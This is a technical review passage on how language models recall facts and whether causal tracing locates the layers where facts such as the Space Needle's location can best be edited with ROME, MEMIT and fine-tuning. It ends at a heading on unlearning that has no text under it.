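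Chughtai and colleagues studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used direct logit attribution, a method that estimates how much each component's output adds to each token's score. They extended it to divide each attention head's contribution among the words it attends to.

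Researchers found attention heads that take nearly all of their contribution from the subject. These subject heads extract the same attribute regardless of which one the prompt is about. When the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raised the model's score for "basketball".

Relation heads do the opposite. Chughtai and colleagues define them, for a given relation, by comparing how much each head adds to the correct answer's score from the relation's words and from the subject's words, averaged over the prompts:

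$$\frac{\text{average contribution from the relation}}{\text{average contribution from the subject}} > 10$$

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest relation head promoted a range of countries and ranked England and the Netherlands above France. Relation heads thus promote typical answers to the question without needing to identify the subject, which gives the model a shortcut in attribute extraction. The MLP layers at the final position did something similar, while mixed heads drew on both the subject and the relation.

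Across the dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. The importance of each group varies by relation. Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of each group and measured the loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable. Removing the relation heads raised the loss by 710% for questions about a landmark's country but only 11% for questions about the main nutrient in a food. For the nutrient questions, removing the subject heads raised the loss by 191%.

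A head that attends only to the relation's words can still depend on the subject if information about the subject has already moved to those words. To test this, Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject and patched them into a prompt with the same relation but another subject. If the heads carried information about the individual subject, the patch should have made the model do worse. For "plays the sport of", performance did not fall on average. For "is in the country of", the average probability of the right answer did not fall, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. The heads therefore depend little on the subject for these relations, though the dependence may not always be negligible.

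This independence may not hold in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, one head attended only to the relation's words but promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for everyone. Earlier heads had evidently moved information about the player to the word "sport". Choe and colleagues found a possible sign of the same process when they ran causal traces on prompts with single-token subjects. Restoring the token just after the subject had a larger effect in these prompts, and they suggest that the model begins predicting the answer at that position.

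The evidence for an additive mechanism comes mainly from one small model and a small set of prompts about common categories such as sports and countries. Chughtai and colleagues also admit that the boundaries between their types of head are somewhat arbitrary. But *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that the mechanism can work in principle. A one-layer model with only attention heads can recall artificial facts perfectly by combining a head for the subject with a head for the relation.

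### When did a stored fact produce the answer?

The invented numbers below show how such a sum could work for "Astrid Lindgren was born in". The subject side includes everything the model takes from her name, and the relation side everything it takes from "was born in". "Children" gets points on the subject side because she wrote children's books.

| Source of points | Sweden | children | France |
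|---|---|---|---|
| Subject side | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation side | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

"Sweden" and "children" would tie on the subject side alone, and the model would answer "France" on the relation side alone. Only the total puts "Sweden" ahead of both other tokens. If these were the only three tokens in the vocabulary, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Suppose the 3 points for "Sweden" on the subject side come from a stored fact about Lindgren's birthplace. They were necessary for the answer, because without them "Sweden" would have come last, but they weren't enough, since "Sweden" needed another point to beat "children". The fact's share of the points for "Sweden", three quarters, means little because adding the same number of points to every token would change that share without changing any probability.

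Comparing the answer with a particular alternative is more informative. "Sweden" beats "France" by 2 points because the subject side gives it a lead of 3 and the relation side reduces that lead by 1. It beats "children" by 1 point, which comes entirely from the relation side. The stored fact therefore explains why the model answered "Sweden" and not another country, while the relation explains why it named a country at all. Someone who asks whether the model recalled Lindgren's birthplace mainly wants to know why it chose that country. In this sense, the stored fact produced the answer, although the answer also depended on the relation.

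The same relation side could also produce a correct answer without a stored fact. If the prompt named a French author about whom the model had learned nothing, and the subject side added no points, the model would still output the correct answer, "France", because it is a common answer to such questions.

The totals also don't show where the subject side's points came from. The 3 points for "Sweden" might all come from the look of the name, or the name might supply 2 and a stored fact 1. In the second case, "Sweden" would still beat "France" by 3 to 2 without the fact, so the fact would make the answer more probable without deciding between the countries. When contributions add, a stored fact can be partly responsible for an answer. A claim that it "produced" the answer therefore needs to specify the alternative and what would have happened without the fact.

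### Facts that change over time

The right answer to some questions depends on the date. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with "Real Madrid" for 2010 and "Juventus" for 2020. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied such facts in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families. They used prompts of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", preceded by five completed examples about other people or organisations. They kept a subject and relation only if the model gave different, correct answers for at least two years.

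This filter is stricter than checking one answer, because a model that relied only on Ronaldo's name would give the same club for both years. It doesn't exclude every guess, since a model might know two of his clubs and match them to the years by luck.

Niwa and colleagues used attention knockout and found that the year affects the answer by two parallel routes. In the early-to-middle layers, the subject's tokens attend to the year, and the final position later attends to the subject. From the middle layers onward, the final position also attends to the year directly.

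To examine the route through the subject, they took the state at the last subject token from the 2010 prompt and patched it into the 2020 prompt. The score for the 2010 answer rose, the score for the 2020 answer fell, and the scores for answers from other years changed little. To check whether the state carried only a general signal for the year, they estimated the average difference that the same change of year made to other subjects' states and added it to the 2020 state. This had at most about a quarter of the effect of the real 2010 state. So most of the change that the year makes to the subject's state is specific to that subject, as one would expect if the model had stored facts about it.

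Niwa and colleagues also found that the relation changes which heads take information from the subject. When they removed what the most relation-sensitive heads had taken from the last subject token, the model's top answer changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model. Removing comparable contributions from other heads changed it in only 8% to 12%. This supports Geva and colleagues' proposal that the relation guides extraction. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a handful of subject heads that worked this way in Pythia-2.8B and considered the mechanism relatively unimportant. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the mechanism's importance may vary with both.

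On the direct route, the MLP layers at the final position turn the year into a preference for an answer. Niwa and colleagues took the information that the final position had drawn from the year in one prompt and transferred it to the other prompt. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in scores between the two prompts. When they prevented the final-position MLP layers from responding, the transfer recovered at most 1%. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studied questions with several correct answers, likewise suggests that attention brings subject information to the final position and that late MLP layers there may use it to promote the answer.

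The effects of the two routes are nearly additive. Niwa and colleagues let only the subject's tokens attend to the year, then only the final position, then both, and measured how far the right answer's score rose above the score of another year's answer. In three models, the sum of the separate gains was within 5% of the joint gain. In the DeepSeek model, it was 7% below the joint gain. Both routes helped in 73% to 82% of the prompts where at least one did, or in 42% to 66% when the researchers required a larger gain to count a route as helping. Weakening the route through the subject did not strengthen the direct one, so neither seems to be a backup for the other.

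How much each route contributes depends on the relation. For political and other positions a person held, the route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain, compared with 20% to 46% for membership of a sports team. These results apply only to English prompts that put the year before the subject. If the year came after the subject, the subject's tokens could not attend to it, so the model would have to use the year some other way.

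## Are facts easiest to edit where tracing locates them?

Meng and colleagues used their editing method, ROME, to test whether the middle MLP layers store facts. If one of these layers stores the Space Needle's location, a small change to that layer should make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, whatever the wording of the prompt, without changing its answers about other buildings.

### How ROME edits a fact

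ROME changes only the second of the two matrices in one MLP layer. This matrix, *W*, turns the layer's intermediate numbers into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a memory in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is the value stored under that key. (These are not the keys and values of attention heads.) At the last subject token, the key would identify the Space Needle and the value would hold properties such as its location.

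Let the columns of a matrix *K* be all the keys the layer has learned, and the columns of *V* the matching values. *W* is then the matrix that minimizes the total squared error between *WK* and *V*. This memory doesn't need a separate neuron for each fact, but all the pairs share the entries of *W*, so writing a new pair can disturb old ones.

ROME first computes the subject's key, *k*. It runs the model on the name after several short random texts, records the vector that enters *W* at the last subject token each time, and averages these vectors. Varying the preceding text helps because the state at "Needle" depends on it. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

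Next, ROME searches for a value, *v*, that produces the new answer. It replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector, then adjusts that vector step by step to make "Paris" more probable. The search also penalises vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. Because the key identifies only the subject, *v* has to encode both the relation and the new object. The search does not require identifying how the model represented "Seattle".

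The last step is to change *W* so that it returns *v* for *k* and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible. Because the old matrix is the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies the first equation below. Minimising the same error under the condition that the new matrix maps *k* to *v* gives the second, where Λ is a vector still to be found:

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

$$\hat{W} K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

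Subtracting the first from the second, and writing *C* for the product of *K* and its transpose, gives the update. The condition on *k* and *v* then fixes Λ:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the target value and the one *W* currently returns. *C* summarises which keys the layer usually receives. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text, because nobody can list every key from training. The method is called rank-one because every row of the change to *W* is a multiple of the same vector.

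A two-dimensional case shows the update at work. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, let the subject's key be (1, 0), and let the new value be (0, 1). At present *W* returns (1, 0) for this key, so the gap is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

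The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But a subject whose key is (0.8, 0.6) takes on 80% of the change because its key overlaps with the edited one, so its value moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). In the same way, editing a fact about the Space Needle could change what the model recalls about other towers.

*C* limits the spillover by reducing the change along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Suppose the subject's key is (1, 1) and *C* is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, because ordinary text uses the first direction more. The key (1, 0) then receives 20% of the change and the key (0, 1) receives 80%. If *C* were the identity matrix, each would receive half.

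### ROME's scores and the layer test

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, making one edit at a time. The first two scores below are the percentage of prompts for which the new object became more probable than the old one. The score for similar subjects is the percentage of prompts for which the old object remained more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low.

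| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

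Fine-tuning adjusts one layer's MLP weights by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. The constrained version limits how far each weight may move. Both could force the new answer, but plain fine-tuning often changed the model's answers about similar subjects, and constrained fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. ROME did well on both tests. The scores only check whether the model prefers the new object to the original one, so a success doesn't mean that the new object became the model's top answer. They also don't measure whether the edit carries over to related questions.

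To check the tracing results, Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the last subject token. At that token, edits to the middle layers were best at carrying over to paraphrases and at leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged. Success on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, and causal tracing had put the peak for MLP outputs around layer 17. They took this match as confirmation that they had found where and how the model stores factual associations.

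The fine-tuning baselines in the same paper fit this pattern less well. In trials on 50 facts, Meng and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked best at layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and layer 21 of GPT-J, and constrained fine-tuning at layer 0 of both (counting from zero). Fifty facts is a small sample, but if the best layer were simply the one where the model stores the fact, it shouldn't vary this much between editing methods.

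### Testing one fact at a time

The layer test compared an average over many edits with an average over many traces. Hase and colleagues instead tested whether the trace of a particular fact predicts how well editing that fact at a given layer will work. They used the 652 facts whose strongest layers they had plotted for GPT-J. They had counted an answer as correct if the right object appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens the model generated.

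They edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, starting from the original model each time. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5. To measure the tracing effect for the same fact and layer, Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers centred on that layer and calculated the share of the lost probability that this recovered. They did this at every token position and kept the largest effect.

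Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 tended to be slightly harder, not easier, to edit at that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and ease of editing was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Measuring the tracing effect only at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edits, did not produce a positive correlation at any layer.

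Hase and colleagues then pooled the results from different layers and used linear regression to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores was explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. Once the edit layer is known, a fact's tracing effect adds almost nothing to a prediction of whether the edit will work.

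### How averages can agree when facts do not

The layer test and the fact-by-fact test can both be right. In this invented example, two facts each have a tracing effect and a rewrite score at three layers:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A, tracing effect | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fact B, tracing effect | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
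| Fact A, rewrite score | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fact B, rewrite score | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average rewrite score | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The trace of Fact A is strongest at the early layer, where editing Fact A works worst, and the trace of Fact B is strongest at the late layer, where editing Fact B works worst. A comparison of averages would still seem to confirm the tracing, because both averages peak at the middle layer.

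An editor who always used the layer with the highest average tracing effect would still choose well in this example. The regressions can't rule out that kind of usefulness. They treat each layer as a separate category, so they attribute any advantage a layer has for all facts to the layer itself, even if average traces could have predicted it. Hase and colleagues show that tracing a particular fact doesn't help in choosing where to edit it. This result is more relevant to the localization hypothesis, which is about where a model stores individual facts.

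Tracing can locate the same fact at different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localization and editing, reports that tracing located "Paris" at layer 12 for the prompt "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", at layer 16 for one that placed the tower "in the middle of" the city, and at layer 20 for one that called it "the most iconic structure in" the city. These layers are in the same broad region, and one fact is weak evidence, but someone choosing a single layer to edit would get a different result from each prompt.

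### Erasing, strengthening and forcing facts

Perhaps inserting a false fact is the wrong kind of edit for this comparison. Tracing looks for the true answer, and the place where a model keeps "Spain" might matter more for deleting "Spain" than for writing "Sweden" over it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, each closer to tracing in some respect. For a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located, they were:

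- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give whatever answer it gave when noise covered the university's name.
- **Fact erasure:** make "Spain" less probable.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" more probable than it already is.
- **Fact forcing:** make the model answer "Spain" even though noise covers the name.

They applied four editing methods to these problems and the original one: ROME, fine-tuning of one layer, fine-tuning of five adjacent layers, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can spread an edit over several layers. A five-layer edit could cover the same five layers that the trace had restored.

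The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in rewrite scores on average across these combinations. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance by at most 3.2 percentage points, from 63.4% to 66.6%, for fact forcing with five-layer fine-tuning. For fact erasure, where one would most expect knowing a fact's location to help, the gain was at most 0.3 points.

Fact forcing is the only one of these problems where the model's input has a noisy subject, as in a trace. Hase and colleagues attribute the somewhat better result to this, because changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other problems. The relationship between tracing results and edit success is statistically reliable here but has little practical use, since nobody needs to edit a model to answer questions about a noisy subject.

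### Was there enough variation to predict?

ROME's rewrite scores vary too little across layers for tracing to explain much. They averaged 99% at layer 6 of GPT-J and above 96% at every other layer tried except the last. If an edit works almost perfectly at every layer, no measurement can predict where it will work better, so a correlation near zero would be uninformative.

The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores mainly because ROME fails at the last layer, layer 28, and works at all the others, which makes the figure less impressive. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Since the average score was above 0.96 at every other layer, the spread could be that wide only if the average at layer 28 was close to zero.

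Hase and colleagues tuned the editing methods so that the rewrite score did not exceed 99%, but this still leaves a narrow range. Repeating the comparison at layer 6 with Meng and colleagues' original measures gave a correlation of −0.006. That doesn't answer the objection either, because the edits were just as successful. A better answer comes from methods and scores with more room to vary. These are the results for inserting a false fact into GPT-J:

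| Method | Score | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Rewrite | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| MEMIT | Rewrite | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | Rewrite | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | Rewrite | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| ROME | Paraphrase | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| MEMIT | Paraphrase | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | Paraphrase | 6.1% | 6.3% |

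With MEMIT and fine-tuning, the edited layer explains between 68% and 78% of the variance in rewrite scores, and tracing explains almost none of the rest. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. For ROME's paraphrase scores, the layer explains about 28% of the variance and tracing adds 2.4 percentage points. Even that small gain may not show that facts are easier to edit where tracing locates them, because the regressions allow a different slope at each layer, so a negative relationship would also increase the variance explained. When Hase and colleagues averaged ROME's rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

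These results answer most of the objection, but they don't establish how much of the remaining variance is predictable at all. CounterFact puts unrelated text in front of its paraphrases, which may make an edit succeed or fail more or less at random. Tracing effects for single facts are also noisy, and noise in either measurement pulls the correlation towards zero. One could estimate the limit by editing and tracing each fact twice, with different random text before the paraphrases and different noise in the traces, and checking how well each measurement predicts its own repeat. Noise could be hiding a weak but real relationship, though probably not one strong enough to make traces a useful guide for editing.

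Most facts may be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them, so Hase and colleagues also tested the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three other layers had at least half the peak layer's effect. Even for these, adding tracing raised the explained variance in ROME's rewrite scores only from 92.7% to 92.9%. Results were similar with a second dataset of factual questions, with GPT-2 XL, and with a different way of locating facts, which set MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

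The best layer also depends on what an editor wants to preserve. Editing one property of a subject can damage the model's other output about it. For example, after one of Meng and colleagues' baseline methods edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. Hase and colleagues measured such damage by checking how well the edited model still predicted the original model's descriptions of each subject. By this measure, later layers were generally better places to edit than earlier ones. Their other scores mostly showed the opposite trend.

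Tracing does seem to have helped researchers choose which token position to use for editing. Hase and colleagues point out that it drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other positions. But this evidence is again an average across facts, and they note that a fact-by-fact analysis would be a better test.

### Later models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeated part of this comparison in 2026 with LLaDA and Dream, two masked diffusion models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used MEMIT to edit four adjacent layers at a time at the last subject token, moved this window through the network, and compared the success of the edits with the average tracing effect for the same layers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put the windows in exactly the same order, was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

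In Dream, the tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working over a much wider range. Unreliable tracing probably doesn't explain this mismatch, because two other localization methods ranked Dream's layers almost exactly as tracing did, each with a correlation of 0.98. The low figure for Dream may be partly another ceiling effect. When edits succeed in most layers, the ranking depends largely on small differences between high scores.

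The correlations of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream neither support nor contradict the fact-by-fact result. The traces came from one dataset and the edits from another, so the researchers compared average curves for different facts, as in Meng and colleagues' layer test. LLaDA's high correlation is compatible with no relationship for individual facts, and Dream's lower one shows that even the averages don't always agree.

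Results from a smaller diffusion model in the same paper, DiffuGPT-m, are a reason for caution about token positions as well. Tracing had its strongest effect at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and only 62% at the first. The researchers conclude that the strongest tracing effects and the most successful edits fall in the same broad region, the early layers within the subject's name, but that the exact peak of a trace need not be the best place to edit. They chose which layers to edit by trying the different windows on 500 facts.

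Some newer work still finds traces useful for choosing layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested an editing method on Gemma3, a model that accepts images as well as text. Using the layers selected by causal tracing gave a reliability score of 95.22, compared with 94.77 for the last three layers. On a finer-grained test of generalization, the score rose from 70.90 to 75.01. The last layers are a weak baseline, though, given how badly ROME did at the last layer of GPT-J. Another method, which chose layers separately for each input, scored slightly higher than tracing on both measures (96.00 and 76.25) but lower on the ordinary test of generalization.

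*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that later studies with other models and set-ups also found that the edit layer predicted editing success better than tracing scores did. It proposes choosing layers from gradients, which estimate how small changes to the weights would affect the old and new answers. For *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers traced Gemma-2-2B and selected layers 3 to 10, where severing the MLP layers had a much larger effect than severing attention. They also checked the choice directly by running MEMIT on eight candidate ranges of layers, using the same 1,000 CounterFact records for each.

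## Why do tracing and editing disagree, and does that count against stored facts?

ROME can rewrite a fact at almost any layer, and tracing a fact barely helps predict where an edit to it will work best. This is surprising if GPT-J stores the Space Needle's location in a few middle MLP layers, since one might then expect edits to work there and fail elsewhere. Researchers have offered several compatible explanations. An edit may outweigh what other layers contribute, or open a route the model did not use before. Good edits may exist in many places regardless of what the model stores there. Recall may also take several layers, so that no single one is the right target.

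### Overriding the other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. Every layer adds to the same running sum, so the edited layer can add enough in favour of "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle" without removing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the middle layers give "Seattle" a lead of 5 points over "Paris", and an edit to a later layer adds 9 points for "Paris". "Paris" then leads by 4 points, although the middle layers still supply their 5 points for "Seattle", and it would get about 98% of the probability if these were the only two tokens. ROME suits this kind of override because it searches for a vector that makes the new answer probable given everything else the model computes.

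Hase and colleagues think that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If that is right, the layers that hold the Space Needle's location do so partly by accident of training, and an editor can put a new location in a layer that could have held the original but doesn't.

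Hase and colleagues raise an objection to their own hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, so later layers must depend on the right input from earlier ones, and it should matter where a fact enters the running sum. They leave this objection unresolved, but an edit is a much smaller change than a swap. The edited layer still processes most inputs as before, and for one subject it adds a vector that later layers can already use.

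ROME's failure at the last layer of GPT-J doesn't help to decide the matter, because the edit would fail there wherever the model stored the fact. ROME writes the new association at the last subject token, and no attention layer follows the last MLP layer to carry it to the end of the prompt.

### Opening an unused route

A layer that normally contributes nothing to an answer can still come to control it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when an experimenter patches an MLP layer's intermediate numbers along one direction instead of replacing them all. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, the experimenter runs it on prompts about the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower, chooses a direction *v* of length one, and gives the second activation the first one's value along *v*:

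$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{Eiffel}} + (v^\top x_{\text{Colosseum}} - v^\top x_{\text{Eiffel}})\,v$$

The model may now answer "Rome" even if *v* is not where the layer encodes the city. The layer's second matrix maps a large set of numbers to a smaller one, so it discards many directions. In GPT-2 small, these make up three quarters of the dimensions. A discarded direction may differ between the two prompts, while a direction that can affect the output may have the same value for both. Patching either direction alone would not change the answer, but patching a mixture of the two can.

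Take a layer with only two intermediate numbers, whose second matrix passes on the second number and discards the first. The Colosseum prompt gives (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower prompt gives (−1, 0). The output is 0 for both, so the layer does nothing to distinguish the buildings. Suppose, though, that an output of 1 would lead later layers to favour "Rome". If *v* is (1, 1)/√2, the two activations differ by √2 along it, and the patch gives

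$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output is now 1, and the model answers "Rome". Copying the whole Colosseum activation would have left the output at 0. The patch worked by creating a value that neither prompt produces.

Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 XL. Patching along them replaced the correct object of a fact with another, but the effect disappeared when they removed the discarded part of the direction. Patching the whole activation also had a negligible effect. When GPT-2 small had to choose between "John" and "Mary", such a patch reduced the correct name's lead in score by 46.7%. Without the discarded part it reduced the lead by only 13.5%, and replacing the whole activation increased the lead by 8%. They found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's learned weights with random numbers.

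Some directions pass these checks. In the same task, Makelov and colleagues found one in the residual stream that kept most of its effect after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads could not use. Their warning is therefore against treating a successful patch alone as enough evidence of what a direction encodes.

The connection with ROME comes from the form of its edit, which adds a matrix *ab*ᵀ to the layer's second matrix. This adds (*b*ᵀ*x*)*a* to the output for an activation *x*. For each edit, Makelov and colleagues looked for a vector *v* such that subtracting (*v*ᵀ*x*)*v* from the activation would change the output in almost the same way. They found close matches in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. The two interventions were similar in how much they raised the new answer's probability, which activations they responded to, and how much they disturbed the model overall.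 When the researchers removed the discarded part of *v*, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most MLP layers that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if those layers play no part in the task. ROME could then succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact. This also partly answers the objection about swapping layers, because an edited layer doesn't need to perform another layer's function if it can write a vector in a direction that later components already read.

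This shows that an edit can work without a stored fact in the edited layer, but not that a particular ROME edit works this way. Layers 20 to 35 are above the layers where average tracing effects and success on paraphrases peaked in GPT-2 XL. So the match is good in the layers where the success of editing most needs explaining, and less is known about the layers where tracing effects peaked. The comparison also didn't test paraphrases or related facts.

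Makelov and colleagues also consider whether the layer contains two signals about the answer that normally cancel out, which the patch separates. They think this is unlikely, partly because it would have to be true of so many layers. They also point out that activating an unused pathway isn't necessarily a problem for editing, since an edit is meant to change the model. But ROME's success doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

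### Good edits in many places

Researchers often check a claim about location by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how much evidence this check provides. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model based on the original Llama, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

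The experiment started with an existing method that trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. These edits made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than the same kind of edit at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

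Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the edits to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. With these trained edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Next they trained edits at 24 random heads, one head at a time. Five of these heads each matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had a highly accurate probe.

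The selected heads seem to have had an advantage originally because the edit was weak. The method calculated its vectors from the same activations it had used to select the heads, so the vectors may have been poor for heads with inaccurate probes. ROME is more like the trained edits because it optimizes a new vector for each fact, so its success in most layers of GPT-J may show only that many layers can control the answer.

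Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and a single adjustment might affect the answers to hundreds of questions. The result may not carry over directly to a fact about one building, which is a much narrower target. Nineteen of the 24 single heads also failed to match the full training, so good edits were common but not available everywhere. The experiment does show that a fair check would compare the best edit at the proposed location with the best edits of the same size elsewhere.

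### Recall spread over several layers

Tracing and editing may also disagree because no single layer stores a fact. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit can succeed by changing any step that recall requires, whether or not the fact is stored there. They use the term "minimal path" for a set of layers that is just enough to produce the answer.

For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token. They first looked for the earliest layer at which processing of the subject could stop and the model still gave the correct answer. To test a layer, they copied the subject's state after it into all the later layers, so that those layers could not change it. They then worked upwards from the input vectors, skipping as many layers as they could at each step without losing the answer.

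In the Merkel example, the model can stop processing her name after layer 9. Passing the name's input vectors directly to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", because the skipped layers hold states from the prompt about Bill Gates. Passing them to layer 4 preserves "German", so the search adds layer 4 to the path. From there, it can skip to layer 8.

To look for alternative paths, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but allowed the path to end later in the network. The path lengths below count the input vectors as one step:

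| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where it ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Cases with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

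The paper's title calls factual retrieval non-contiguous, but that describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the main paths are unbroken runs of early layers. The evidence that recall takes several layers is more consistent across the two models. But a layer can be required for recall without containing part of the fact.

The alternative paths suggest a good deal of redundancy. In 35.4% of Llama prompts and 32.8% of Qwen prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of a main path to the end of an alternative one and still get the right answer. Their search covered only a small part of the possible combinations, so there may be more paths. But the researchers don't know whether the models use the deeper layers this way during normal runs. The search can send a subject's input vectors directly to a layer that would normally receive a much more developed state, so some alternative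 paths may work only when an experimenter forces the model to use them.

If several layers are required, changing any one of them might prevent the model from answering "German". This helps explain why a fact can be disrupted at many layers, but it doesn't explain why edits also work in layers after the path ends. ROME worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, whereas in Llama and Qwen the subject usually needed no further processing after the first quarter of the network. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but an edit that late is unlikely to change a step needed to enrich the subject.

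Another experiment by Hochman and colleagues suggests how late edits might work. They let the model complete the main path, then replaced the subject's state in the later layers with the other subject's. The model lost the correct answer in more than 99% of cases. Those later layers had nothing essential left to compute about Merkel, but they still carried her state to the attention heads that read it. An edit there could change the answer by overriding the information before those heads read it, without affecting the weights that supplied it.

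### Does knowing the location help with unlearning?

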